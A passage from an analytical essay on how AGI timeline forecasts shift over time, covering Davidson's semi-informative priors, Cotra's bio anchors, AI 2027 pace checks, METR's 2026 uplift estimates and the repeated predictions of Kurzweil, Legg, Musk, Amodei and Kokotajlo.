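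He chose the first-trial probability by comparing AGI with other things people have tried to do. He listed 11 ambitious technologies that scientific fields had set out to build and succeeded in building, with a median completion time of 75 years. After allowing for the failures missing from the list, he got about 1/300 a year. Famous mathematical conjectures gave about 1/170, although he doubted that proving a conjecture is much like building AGI. He settled on a range from 1/1,000 to 1/100 with a central value of 1/300, and called all of these arguments fairly weak. Epoch AI's *Grokking "Semi-informative priors over AI timelines"* (2022), a guide to the report, stresses that the framework depends very heavily on this one input.

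With a first-trial probability of 1/300, one virtual success and calendar years counted from 1956, the chance of AGI arriving by 2036 was 4.2% as of 2020. Counting from 2000 instead raises it only to 4.8%, so the starting year now matters much less. The result depends mostly on the first-trial probability, with values from 1/1,000 to 1/100 giving chances from 1.5% to 8.9%.

By the end of 2026, the central value gives a yearly chance of 1/370 and a median wait of 369 years, up from 299 years in 1956. The median date still moves two years later for every year that passes, as under Laplace's rule, but after seventy years of failure the wait is less than a quarter longer than at the start. The wait grows by such a small fraction because the forecaster assumed from the beginning that AGI would be very hard, so the failures are only weak evidence.

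Davidson concluded that the failure to build AGI so far mainly counts against very short timelines. Someone who in 1956 saw a 20% chance that AGI is impossible, and a 10% chance that it would arrive in the first year if it is possible, would have been 67% sure by 2020 that it is impossible. If they had instead given the first year a 1 in 300 chance, they would have been only 23% sure.

Calendar years are a crude unit, so Davidson also tried two others. One counts each 1% increase in the total researcher-years spent on AI as a trial, and the other counts each 1% increase in the most computing power anyone has used to develop an AI system. Both quantities were growing fast, so the years up to 2036 contained many more trials. His central estimate of the chance of AGI by 2036 rose from 4% with calendar years to 8% with researcher-years and 15% with computing power. Weighting the three about equally,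 and leaving some probability for AGI being impossible, he arrived at 8% by 2036, with a range from 1% to 18%, and 20% by 2100. Sarma and colleagues describe the framework's central estimates as ranging from the 2030s to mid-century, but Davidson's own central forecast puts the median after 2100.

He also calculated the forecast for the case where AGI hadn't arrived by 2025. The chance of AGI by 2036 falls from 8.0% to 4.6%, partly because five of the sixteen years have passed and partly because five more failures lower the estimated chance per year. If AGI has not arrived, the isolated forecaster would now put the chance at 4.6%.

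The choice of trial can also decide whether the date recedes at all. Suppose every researcher-year has the same unknown chance of producing AGI, and total researcher-years grow by 11% a year, which is Davidson's central assumption. If we average over the unknown chance as Ord does, the probability that AGI still hasn't arrived ends up inversely proportional to total researcher-years. It therefore halves whenever that total doubles, which takes between six and seven years, and the median wait stays at that length for as long as the growth lasts. This happens because the hazard rate is rising exponentially, which is the first of the two cases in which the Lindy effect fails.

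Under Davidson's definition, by contrast, a trial is a 1% increase in total researcher-years, so later researcher-years count for less than earlier ones. Steady growth then produces the same number of trials every year, and the date recedes again. The argument for a receding date therefore depends partly on whether research has diminishing returns, with the latest thousand researchers adding less than the first thousand did.

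A commenter on the LessWrong copy of Epoch AI's guide argued that a "first trial" for AGI is not clearly defined and has no sensible probability, let alone one that bears on all later trials. The objection has some force, because nobody could have observed a first-trial probability of 1/300, and Davidson thought that reasonable people could differ from his numbers by a factor of three or more. But choosing this probability makes explicit how hard the problem looked at the outset, a judgment that Laplace's rule hides.

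### The same reasoning applied to progress

The argument so far applies the Lindy effect to the absence of AGI. In *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*, a May 2026 essay on his blog Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander applies it to the trend of AI progress instead and reaches the opposite conclusion.

Alexander agrees with the remark that every exponential curve eventually flattens into an S-shape, or sigmoid, but says this doesn't tell anyone when. Forecasters have wrongly predicted, year after year, that the growth of solar power was about to level off. He says the best approach is to understand what drives the trend, as an epidemiologist does with an outbreak. Someone who doesn't understand it should assume that it will last about as long again as it already has. Alexander dates the current era of AI to 2019, so this rule gives seven more years and a 22% chance that the trend ends within two.

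His other essay that month, *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, responds to people who think AGI needs a new idea as important as the transformer, the 2017 design behind today's language models. Because nine years had passed since the transformer, he puts the median wait for the next idea as important at nine years, with a 25% chance that it comes within three. For an idea as important as deep learning, which he dates to 2010, the median is sixteen years, with a 25% chance within five. He calls these waits a "useful upper bound" because the number of AI researchers has grown so fast that discoveries should come sooner than they used to.

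Alexander and Davidson disagree about which way the Lindy estimate errs. Davidson thinks it usually underestimates the wait, because even before most large undertakings start, we can expect them to take a long time. For example, nobody would expect a building that has stood for a month to come down in another month. Sevilla and Erdil give the same warning about cases with a short record and good reason to expect a long wait.

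A record of nine years is short. On Alexander's list of landmarks, 43 years separate the multi-layer perceptron of 1967 from modern deep learning, and seven separate deep learning from the transformer. The growing number of researchers is a good reason to expect shorter gaps in future, but that would have to outweigh the possibility that the next idea is harder to find. Nine years is therefore better read as a rough middle estimate than as an "upper bound". If another year passes without a new paradigm, the same reasoning gives ten years, and the estimated date moves from 2035 to 2037.

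The trend estimate also has weak points. Alexander admits that he doesn't know what it means to assume a Pareto distribution for AI. One contributor to the Hacker News discussion of *The sigmoids won't save you* objected that the Lindy effect can't be applied to trends as if they were static objects. People also tend to notice a trend only after it has grown large, which undermines the assumption of a random moment, just as it does for AGI. And his collection of premature announcements includes only trends that continued. The airspeed record, which he also mentions, stopped rising when nobody had a reason to pay for faster aircraft.

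The two uses of the Lindy effect can give one person conflicting forecasts. Suppose someone believes that three more years of progress at the present rate would produce AGI. The trend has lasted seven years, so the Lindy effect gives a 7/10, or 70%, chance that it lasts three more. The absence of AGI has lasted seventy years, so Laplace's rule gives a 4% chance that it ends within three, or 17% counting from 2012. The Lindy estimate is a default for people who know only how long something has lasted. This person also believes that three years of progress would be enough, and that belief accounts for nearly all of the gap between 4% and 70%. The 70% is only as reliable as that belief, but if the belief is well supported, the 4% is obsolete.

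### How much a year without AGI should count

Each year without AGI favors a lower estimate of its yearly chance of arriving over a higher one. It multiplies the odds of the higher estimate against the lower by the ratio of the probabilities they give to a year without AGI. For estimates of 10% and 1%, that ratio is 0.90 ÷ 0.99, or about 0.91, so the odds halve after a little over seven years without AGI.

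| Rival views of the yearly chance | Years without AGI that halve the odds of the higher one |
|---|---|
| 50% against 10% | 1.2 |
| 10% against 1% | 7.3 |
| 1% against 0.1% | 77 |

A forecaster who keeps saying "probably next year" should quickly lose confidence and push the date back by several years for each missed prediction. Someone whose timeline was always around a century learns almost nothing from a decade without AGI. Between these extremes, that decade does count as evidence, but other evidence can easily outweigh it. For example, a single test result that is twice as likely under a 10% yearly chance of AGI as under a 1% chance cancels out the evidence from seven years without AGI.

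Elapsed time is the best evidence available when a forecaster knows little about how long similar developments take and cannot tell how close this one is. Ord notes that someone who has studied a table of human mortality learns almost nothing from one more person reaching a given age, because the table already reflects millions of lives. No such table exists for AGI, which happens at most once, so a forecaster who wants better evidence than elapsed time needs some measure of how close AGI is. Davidson gives the example of the number of transistors on a chip, which grew so steadily for decades that anyone could extrapolate when it would pass a given level without considering how long people had been waiting. He deliberately set aside all such evidence about AI, and said that the more readers trust it, the less they should rely on his numbers.

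## Measured progress and the case for counting down

Many AI forecasters think they can measure how close the milestone is. They estimate how capable an AI system must be to reach it, or how much computing power it would take to train one, and then how fast the field is approaching that level. One division gives the wait:

wait = remaining distance ÷ rate of progress

Suppose the milestone needs a score of 200 on some index, the best system today scores 150, and scores rise by 10 points a year. The expected wait is five years. A year later the best system scores 160 and the expected wait is four years. Nobody expected the milestone at a score of 160, so its absence is no evidence that it is hard. The median date hasn't moved, so the drift is 0. This forecaster thinks the milestone has almost no chance of arriving now and a high chance once scores get close to 200, which is what the hazard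 rule requires for a countdown.

The forecast can be wrong about either the rate of progress or the score the milestone requires. If scores rise by only 5 points a year, the best system scores 155 after the first year. A forecaster who still assumes 10 points now says four and a half years, so the forecast date moves six months later every year. A forecaster who corrects the rate says nine years, which moves the date five years later at once. If the rate is right but the milestone requires a score of 220, the countdown reaches zero and then restarts at two years.

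The required level may also rise while people are waiting, as they find out what the milestone takes. If scores actually rise by r points a year, the forecaster assumes a, and the required level rises by m, then

drift = 1 − (r − m) ÷ a

The drift is 0 only if the assumed rate is right and the target doesn't move. If the target rises as fast as the scores, the drift is 1 and the forecast stays at "ten years".

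Even a year exactly on trend can change a forecast. Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) treats steady progress in 2025 as a reason to trust extrapolations of METR's time horizon, and so to raise the probability that AI will fully automate AI research by 2033. But unusually fast progress in 2025 had seemed quite plausible beforehand, and its absence lowered the chance of an early arrival. The essay gives this second effect at least as much weight. A forecaster can simply subtract a year from the expected wait only if they had expected on-trend progress all along.

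### Bio anchors and the wrong rate

Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report *Biological Anchors*, the landmark AI forecast of its time, used this kind of division. Cotra measured distance in FLOPs, the arithmetic operations used to train a system. GPT-3, the most advanced model of 2020, had taken about 10^23. To estimate how many AGI would need, she averaged several guesses from biology, such as the computation a human brain performs. The strangest guess was 10^45, for all the animal brains in evolutionary history. For the rate, she combined growth in spending, falling chip prices and algorithmic progress, which lets developers get the same result with fewer operations. Her median date for AGI was 2053.

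In Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, Scott Alexander revisited Cotra's forecast using John Crox's 2025 comparison with Epoch AI's data. Cotra had expected effective computing power, which counts both more chips and better methods, to grow 3.6-fold a year, whereas it grew 10.7-fold. She was close on spending and chip prices, but she estimated algorithmic progress at about 30% a year and it was 200%.

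Alexander describes the whole gap as about twelve orders of magnitude, a factor of a trillion. Growth of 3.6 times a year would close that gap in 22 years, and growth of 10.7 times a year would close it in under 12. The real models are more elaborate, but the proportion is similar. When Crox put the measured rates into a 2023 version of Tom Davidson's model, its forecast moved from 2043 to 2030.

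The biological guesses, which critics attacked most, mattered much less than the growth rate. At the measured rate, a tenfold error in the estimate of the computing power AGI needs shifts the predicted date by only about a year, whereas an error in the growth rate lengthens or shortens the entire wait. Alexander notes that keeping only the most plausible guess, based on a human brain working on tasks that take hours to days, barely changes the result.

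Cotra had said that she spent the least time on algorithmic progress. Her main source was a study which found that the computation needed to match a 2012 image classifier halved every 16 months, meaning efficiency grew about 70% a year. She lowered that rate because she thought researchers could improve faster on a narrow benchmark than on a system that could transform the economy. Later research found that the rate of progress varies about tenfold between tasks and is slowest on easy ones such as that classifier, where researchers have already found most of the savings.

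Someone who accepted the 2053 forecast in 2020 and counted down would now say 27 years. Alexander thinks that date was about twenty years too late. His judgment depends on current forecasts, since AGI by most definitions hasn't arrived, but the forecast's error about the rate of progress doesn't. Epoch AI measured that error within five years, long before the date itself could be tested.

### Pace checks against AI 2027

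A detailed scenario can also be used to measure progress. *AI 2027*, which Kokotajlo, Lifland and others published in April 2025, describes month by month, with many figures, how AI might advance to superintelligence by the end of 2027. Comparing those figures with what happened gives the pace of progress in scenario months per real month.

In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo estimated in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that progress was running at about 65% of the scenario's pace. At that rate, the scenario's 24 months from April 2025 to April 2027 would take about 37 months, so events it places in April 2027 would happen around May 2028. AI Futures still used 65% in April 2026 and forecast an Automated Coder in 2028. By August, Lifland and colleagues judged the pace to be 70–90%, which would put the April 2027 events between July 2027 and February 2028.

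As long as progress continues at the same pace, the projected date stays the same and the remaining wait gets shorter. A new estimate of the pace can move the date earlier or later.

The 65% figure covers measures that varied widely, though. The scenario predicted that the best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but it reached only 74.5%. OpenAI's annualized revenue reached about $20 billion, against a predicted $18 billion. The blog Second Thoughts objected that the 65% came mostly from benchmark scores and data centers, while coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers, had reached only 17% of the predicted value. Uplift is the measure closest to the milestone the scenario is about. Part of the shortfall comes from an error in the starting point, as Lifland and Kokotajlo had since lowered their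 estimate of how much AI was helping in early 2025.

A pace check also assumes that the past pace will last. Lifland and Kokotajlo expected growth in training compute and research staff to slow. At a constant 65% of the scenario's pace, its one-year takeoff from full coding automation to superintelligence would stretch from late 2027 to mid-2029. With the expected slowdown, it would run from mid-2028 to mid-2030.

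### How the AI Futures Model measures distance

The same group also forecasts with a simulation, the AI Futures Model. The version in *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (December 2025) predicted full coding automation three to five years later than the model behind *AI 2027* did. Much of the change came from assuming that AI would speed up AI research less before coding was fully automated.

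To turn progress into a date, the model needs a level of progress that corresponds to an Automated Coder. At first it measured progress with METR's time horizon, so the remaining distance was the number of doublings left. In April 2026 Kokotajlo cut the doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and he cut the horizon an Automated Coder would need, at 80% reliability, from three years of human work to one, because Anthropic's Opus 4.6 had impressed him.

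If today's horizon is one hour and a working year has 2,000 hours, then with the old figures the horizon must double 12.6 times, which takes 69 months. The nearer target alone shortens this by 9 months, and the faster doubling alone shortens it by 19. In the actual model, doubling speeds up over time, so the waits are shorter. Nobody knows what horizon an Automated Coder needs, or whether any finite horizon would be enough.

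In August, Lifland and colleagues added two other measures, revenue and coding uplift. For revenue, they estimate how fast the leading company's sales rise with AI capability and guess what sales would be when an Automated Coder arrives. They prefer coding uplift because the level needed is easier to guess. Their simple version assumes that uplift minus one, the extra speed that AI provides, grows exponentially. Kokotajlo's median estimates were that uplift was 2x in August, that the extra speed doubles every 5 months, and that uplift would be 20x for an Automated Coder. The extra speed would then have to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, and would put the Automated Coder in May 2028.

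The first row of the table has his figures, and each of the others changes one of them.

| Uplift in August 2026 | Doubling time | Uplift needed | Wait | Automated Coder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2x | 5 months | 20x | 21 months | May 2028 |
| 4x | 5 months | 20x | 13 months | September 2027 |
| 1.2x | 5 months | 20x | 33 months | May 2029 |
| 2x | 3.5 months | 20x | 15 months | November 2027 |
| 2x | 5 months | 32x | 25 months | September 2028 |

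The alternatives come from the same post. Anthropic's staff reported an uplift of 4x in a survey, while a METR experiment had found 1.04x to 1.2x. The staff surveys imply a doubling time of about 3.5 months after a correction for one unusually strong model. The full simulation's median for the uplift needed is 32x. As with bio anchors, the target affects the forecast least. Today's uplift is the least certain input, though it seems like it should be the easiest to observe.

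In February METR (2026) called its latest experiment an unreliable signal, mainly because more developers were refusing to take part if they might have to work without AI. Their refusal probably made the measured speed-up too low, whereas survey figures are probably too high. In a survey that METR (2026) published in May, respondents reported that AI had tripled their speed but raised the value of their work by only 1.4 to 2 times. In July Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, used Anthropic's figure that its staff merge eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024 to conclude that AI more than doubles researchers' output, though others at METR disagreed with him.

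Kokotajlo was struck that estimates based on time horizon, uplift and revenue all gave nearly the same date. But he had chosen the parameters for all three, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if three separate teams had produced them.

### The November 2026 revision

A small METR team spent eleven weeks between August and October 2026 studying Anthropic, using internal data and about fifteen staff interviews, for METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The team mainly used an index that combines many benchmarks into one score, and included models that Anthropic hadn't released. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that scores since October 2025 had risen 1.9 times as fast as in the previous year and a half, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

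Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that other ways of analyzing the benchmarks give a speedup of anywhere from 1.1 to 2.9 times, and that including other companies' models lowers the estimate from 1.9 to 1.4. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration, and guessed that AI's help with research accounted for about 80% of it. Since 80% of the extra 0.9 is about 0.7, AI's help alone would make progress about 1.7 times as fast as before, and a year's work would take about seven months.

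Lifland and colleagues calculated that this was five months ahead of *AI 2027*, which had been running ahead of reality until then. Less than three months earlier, the most aggressive of their distributions, Kokotajlo's, had given under 4% to a speed-up of 1.7x or more by November. They now forecast the Superhuman AI Researcher, the point at which a company would rather keep only its AI researchers than have the world's best human researchers without any AI. They used several methods:

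| Method | Superhuman AI Researcher |
|---|---|
| AI Futures Model, keeping only simulated futures with a 1.7x speed-up in November 2026 | February 2027 |
| Extrapolating "research taste", the skill of choosing and interpreting experiments | July or September 2027 |
| Extrapolating how much more uplift each point on the capability index brings | July or December 2027 |
| Extrapolating the share of research tasks that Anthropic has automated | Late 2027 |
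| A simple model by Tom Davidson | Some time in 2027 |
| Extrapolating the uplift that staff report | Mid-2028 |

All the authors concluded that this milestone will probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows down. Kokotajlo's median in August had been the end of 2028, so his forecast moved at least a year earlier in three months, a drift of −4 or lower. It moved because the rate of progress rose. At 1.7 times the old rate, five years of progress take less than three, and the rate should keep rising if better AI caused the increase.

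The February 2027 date deserves the least trust. It comes from running many simulated futures and keeping only those that matched METR's estimate of a 1.7x speed-up, much as a forecaster crosses out the years that have passed. But under 4% of Kokotajlo's simulated futures had a speed-up that large, so the date depends on very unlikely outcomes under his assumptions. An observation that unlikely is also evidence against the model. Suppose someone was 90% sure that the model was sound, and thought a 1.7x speed-up had a 4% chance if the model was sound and a 40% chance if it wasn't. After seeing the speed-up, they should be only 47% sure. Lifland and colleagues looked for the model's mistake but reached no firm conclusion.

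Outsiders also can't easily check how much AI contributed to the speed-up, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. 新智元's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), a Chinese report on the revision, points out that public data support the 1.9x, while the 80% and the 1.7x depend much more on METR's reading of confidential material.

Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, argues that experimental compute, the chips researchers use to try out ideas, explains part of the faster progress. METR ruled out training compute as the main cause but did not rule out experimental compute. If experimental compute had grown to twice its trend level, progress would run at about 1.24x with no extra help from AI. Tadepalli also doubts the uplift reported by Anthropic's staff, which reached 12x in informal polls. Even 7x would imply that the company would rather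 lose 98% of its researchers than its best models. OpenAI asked its researchers about similar trades, and their answers imply an uplift of about 1.3x, enough to speed up overall progress by only 10–12%. Tadepalli thinks the true figure is higher, but not by much.

Others accept the direction of the revision but not its size. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) that METR's result shouldn't have surprised anyone who had listened to the companies. But in *Quickly, There's No Time* (2026), he puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50% and warns that small changes in acceleration can move the dates a great deal. His caution seems right. The case for a faster rate is strong, but the new dates also require AI to be the main cause, because a speed-up that comes from extra chips will end when the supply of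 chips can't keep up.

### When the inputs run short

A rate of progress may not last, even if it is measured correctly. Reasoning models, for example, work through a problem step by step before answering, and the careers organization 80,000 Hours reports that more than two-thirds of their improvement came from giving them more time to think. Companies could go from almost no thinking time to a minute, but the world doesn't have enough chips to go from one minute to a hundred for ordinary use. A forecaster who extrapolated from 2024 and 2025 would have been assuming that companies could repeat a one-time gain, although so far they have always found something else to scale up.

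A similar limit applies to the whole field. AI companies have grown by drawing chips, electricity and technical staff away from other uses. 80,000 Hours expects AI to use a huge share of all three by 2032 if current growth rates continue. Money could run short too, since the next step might be a single model that costs $1 trillion or even $10 trillion to train. If AGI hasn't arrived between about 2028 and 2032, progress would continue, but only as fast as the world can build new chip factories and better chips.

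A forecaster who believes this expects a high hazard rate now and a lower one later. Suppose that at the start of 2027 they give the milestone a 50% chance of arriving before 2033, spread evenly over the six years. If it hasn't arrived by then, they expect a constant hazard rate with a median wait of 20 more years. A second forecaster agrees, except that they put the chance of arrival before 2033 at 70%.

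| Start of year, no arrival so far | 50% before 2033: median date | Median wait | 70% before 2033: median date | Median wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | January 2033 | 6 years | April 2031 | 4.3 years |
| 2030 | April 2041 | 11.3 years | October 2032 | 2.8 years |
| 2033 | January 2053 | 20 years | January 2053 | 20 years |

For the first forecaster, three years without AI's arrival eliminate 25 of the 100 percentage points of probability. The new median is the old 62.5th percentile, which falls 8.3 years after the window closes, so the median date has moved eight years later in three years. The second forecaster seems to be counting down in 2030, but has to add 20 years when the window closes. Both have been consistent throughout. In the table, the only new evidence is that AI has not arrived. A forecaster who saw in 2030 that progress was nearly complete would raise the probability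 of arrival in the next few years.

The evidence from 2026 supports the idea of a window but doesn't settle when it closes. That spring, Todd suggested in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that the jump in ability of Anthropic's model Mythos might come from an unusually large increase in training compute that the company couldn't sustain, and he saw signs that compute prices were rising. METR's finding suggests the window could stay open longer, since a company that gets more progress from the same growth in training compute can get further before the inputs run short. AIs that do research could also relieve the shortage of human researchers, but not the shortage of chips and power, which they would probably make worse. If METR is right about the cause, the forecaster should move from the 50% column towards the 70% column, but still expect a long wait if 2033 comes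 without the milestone.

### When the target is unknown or moves

Skeptics object that the distance is a guess because nobody knows what level the milestone requires. This weakens the countdown but doesn't remove it. Suppose that, on the earlier index where the best system scores 150 and gains 10 points a year, the forecaster considers every required score from 150 to 250 equally likely. The median is 200, which is five years away. A year later the best system scores 160 and the milestone hasn't arrived, so only the range from 160 to 250 is left. The median is now 205, which is four and a half years away, so the drift is 0.5.

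A harder problem is that estimates of how far AI still has to go depend on which tasks are measured. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* estimates that, compared with METR's tasks, the time horizon is about 20 times as long on software tasks with easily checked results and two or three times shorter on tasks picked at random inside AI companies. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, finds a much larger gap between METR's horizons and those inside companies. He extrapolated METR's horizons to the newest models and found that, at 80% reliability, they were 33 times as long as the horizons OpenAI reports from its internal work and 41 times as long as Google's.

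With a doubling time of four months, a factor of 33 is about five doublings, or 20 months. If that were the whole difference, the date would move once and the countdown would continue. But Naam also finds that the gap is widening, because OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than the extrapolation did, which would make the rate wrong as well as the distance. For an Automated Coder, the internal measure is more relevant, because a company can't lay off its engineers while they still handle the messy tasks that AI fails at. METR itself is finding the distance harder to track. The full title of Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, adds that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure.

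Some milestones may need something that none of these yardsticks measure. Tadepalli notes that people with long timelines often expect AI to automate AI research first and then get stuck in other fields, where good training data are hard to collect. METR studied only the first step. Someone who holds this view can count down to a Superhuman AI Researcher because of METR's report, without shortening the wait they expect between that milestone and an AI that outperforms experts in every field.

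## Individual forecasters who have repeated their predictions

Drift is easiest to measure when one person has predicted the date of the same milestone more than once. Few people have done this carefully enough to calculate drift, and most of those who have gave only a year. AI Futures, which has reconstructed its own members' forecasts back to 2018, treats a year given alone as the middle of that year, and this convention works for other forecasters too.

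### Kurzweil and Legg: the same date

Ray Kurzweil, an American inventor and futurist, has predicted since 1999 that AGI will arrive in 2029. He based the year on the growth of computing speed, according to the journalist Darren Orf (2026). He has also stated the forecast in a form that is easier to check, predicting that a computer will pass the Turing test by 2029. In this test, a judge talks to a machine and a person and tries to tell which is which. In 2002 he bet money on this prediction against the software entrepreneur Mitch Kapor. He still holds to a date around 2029, according to a Hungarian news report, ma.hu's *2045-re milliószorosára nőhet az emberi intelligencia egy neves jövőkutató szerint* (2026).

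Kurzweil's drift is 0 over 27 years, and the wait has gone from thirty years to three. By the hazard rule, that is coherent only if he gave AGI almost no chance of arriving in any of those years. He may well have thought so, since a forecast based on computing speed rules out AGI until computers are fast enough. But his date also stayed the same through 27 years of news, including the whole deep learning boom. Perhaps the news happened to leave his estimate unchanged, or perhaps he doesn't revise it, and we can't tell which from a single year with no probabilities around it. The forecast's exact wording also matters, because if Brockman is right that OpenAI reached AGI in 2026, "by 2029" was correct but "in 2029" was three years too late.

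In a 2011 interview, Shane Legg, who co-founded the AI company DeepMind, gave human-level AI a 10% chance by 2018, 50% by 2028 and 90% by 2050. In October 2023 he still gave AGI a 50% chance by 2028. In December 2025 he gave about the same odds for "minimal AGI", his term for an AI that can do the mental tasks people typically can. His drift over those fourteen years is also 0.

Legg can't have been simply counting down, though, because his 2011 forecast put about a third of the probability before October 2023, if we interpolate between his percentiles on a logarithmic scale. If he had learned only that AGI had not arrived, his new median would have been the old 66th percentile, which falls around 2033. He said 2028, so other evidence must have moved his median about five years earlier, cancelling the delay and making his view look unchanged to anyone who knew only the median.

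### Musk: the same wait

In December 2015 Elon Musk, the head of Tesla, expected fully autonomous cars in about two years, or around the end of 2017. In April 2019 he told investors that Tesla would have more than a million robotaxis on the road in 2020. In January 2021 he was highly confident that Tesla's cars would drive themselves more reliably than a human by the end of that year.

Between December 2015 and January 2021, Musk's predicted date moved back four years in about five, a drift of 0.8 years per year. The predicted wait shrank from two years to one and then stayed there, so it is fair to say of his later statements that autonomous driving was always a year away. Those statements also describe three different events: autonomy in general, a large fleet of taxis, and a level of reliability. Tesla began carrying paying passengers in Austin in June 2025, with a safety monitor in the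 car. Whether that ended the wait depends on which of the three events Musk is held to.

His forecasts for AI have a shorter history and a slightly different pattern. In July 2020 he expected AI to be vastly smarter than humans in less than five years, or by mid-2025. In March 2024 he thought AI would probably be smarter than any single human by the following year. The date had hardly moved in almost four years, a drift of about 0.1. *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (AI Forecast Ledger, 2026) lists his claim about the end of 2025 as missed. In January 2026 he moved the date to the end of that year, or 2027 at the latest, a drift of between 0.5 and 1.1 since March 2024.

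An honest forecaster with a narrow forecast would also postpone like this, so one postponement proves little. If 2027 also passes and Musk again says "next year", his AI forecasts will look much more like his driving forecasts.

### Anthropic and Amodei: a date that is almost here

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, seems to be the only AI company with an official date. In March 2025 it told the White House's science and technology office that it expected "powerful AI" to emerge in late 2026 or early 2027. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had described powerful AI in an essay the previous October:

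- It is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner across most relevant fields.
- It can do anything a person could do working at a computer, with more skill than the most capable humans.
- It can work on its own for days or weeks.
- The company can run millions of copies, each at 10 to 100 times human speed.

Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, an essay from late 2025, interprets the prediction as meaning AI that could automate AI research almost completely, along with nearly all remote research work in most fields and most white-collar jobs that people can do remotely. The essay would count the prediction as false if AI obviously can't do any of these by the start of July 2027. It estimates that Anthropic was about 50% confident, because "we expect" sounds like more than 50%, while Amodei's "could" on other occasions sounds more like 25%. Its author gave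 the prediction a 6% chance of coming true.

In December 2026 the date has not yet lapsed. Redwood Research also worked backwards from powerful AI in March 2027 to what should be visible on the way:

| Date | What Anthropic's forecast would require |
|---|---|
| September 2026 | AI speeds up research engineers about fivefold |
| December 2026 | AI does all or virtually all research engineering |
| February 2027 | AI does all or virtually all AI research |
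| March 2027 | Powerful AI |

Anthropic passed the September checkpoint if its staff's informal polls are right, but Tadepalli doubts them. The December checkpoint looks like a miss, because Anthropic's employees were still reporting in October how much AI sped up their own work, which would be pointless if AI had fully automated it. Lifland and colleagues, whose forecasts are now among the most aggressive, don't expect even a Superhuman AI Researcher before 2027, and they expect Top-Expert-Dominating AI, which is close to Amodei's description, later still.

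Powerful AI will probably arrive later than Anthropic predicted, but Anthropic's date may still prove closer than its critics' forecasts. A critic at Redwood Research thought that AI at least as capable as Amodei's "powerful AI" was plausible within five years and more likely than not within ten, which implies a median in the first half of the 2030s. If powerful AI arrives at the end of 2027, Anthropic will have been wrong by less than a year and the critic by several years. The critic's 6% probability that Anthropic would meet its deadline would still look reasonable, because powerful AI would have arrived after it.

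Even a forecaster who keeps all of Anthropic's original assumptions should name a later date today. Redwood Research reasons that anyone who gave powerful AI a 50% chance by early 2027 must have given it more than a 25% chance before October 2026, since the probability has to be spread out somewhat. October 2026 has passed without powerful AI. If exactly 25% of the probability was on dates before then, the new median is the old 62.5th percentile, which falls after early 2027.

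In October 2024 Amodei wrote that powerful AI could come as early as 2026, and in January 2026 he wrote that it could be as little as one to two years away. Both times he added that it could take much longer. The earliest date he considered plausible therefore moved from 2026 to 2027 in fifteen months, or about 0.8 years per year that passed. His median might have moved differently from this early bound.

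In March 2025 he also made a shorter-term forecast, that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months and essentially all of it within a year. AI Forecast Ledger marks the 90% forecast as missed. Redwood Research agrees, with some qualifications, that it didn't come true on time, and adds that lines of code are a poor measure of progress. Anthropic's engineers reported being only 20–40% faster when AI was probably writing most of the code they committed.

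Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, judges the predictions of AI company leaders less harshly. He finds that what they expected in six months usually took six to eighteen months, or one to three times as long. Applying this range to the wait of about two years that Anthropic announced in March 2025 would put powerful AI between 2027 and 2031. The range comes from near-term predictions, and nobody knows whether it holds for a prediction this large.

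### Kokotajlo and Lifland: both directions

Daniel Kokotajlo's predictions are among the best documented of any forecaster's, because he has stated his median publicly for years and AI Futures collected the quotations. The drift in each row of this table is measured from the row above.

| Forecast made | Median date | Median wait | Drift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 2070 | 52 years | |
| Early 2020 | 2050 | 30 years | about −12 |
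| November 2020 | 2030 | 10 years | about −25 |
| December 2022 | 2027 | 4.5 years | −1.5 |
| January 2025 | 2027 | 2.5 years | 0 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | 4.9 years | 3.5 |
| April 2026 | mid-2029 | 3.2 years | about −7 |

The dates 2070 and 2050 are the least reliable, because Kokotajlo never stated them. AI Futures inferred them from his forecasts on the platform Metaculus, where in 2018 he gave a 30% chance of human-level AI by 2040 and in early 2020 a 40% chance. This ten-point increase moved the median twenty years earlier because most of his probability lay beyond 2040, spread thinly over many years, so small changes in probability move the median a long way. The direction of the change is reliable, but its size comes largely from the conversion.

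From December 2022 to January 2025, Kokotajlo kept saying 2027. This is consistent with a pure countdown, but his median could have moved by almost a year in either direction and still fallen within 2027, a drift of about −0.5 to 0.5 years per calendar year. When he joined OpenAI in 2022, he had thought AGI would probably come by 2029. He later wrote that things had gone mostly as he expected, which would give him little reason to change his date.

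His median date moved back almost three and a half years during 2025. It went to 2028 in February, to the end of 2029 by August, and to December 2030 by January 2026. The wait until his median date grew from two and a half years to almost five. Non-arrival can explain only a small part of this, since he could not have put much probability on 2025 while his median was 2027. Most of the change came from his judgement that progress was slower than he had assumed and from a new model of the remaining steps.

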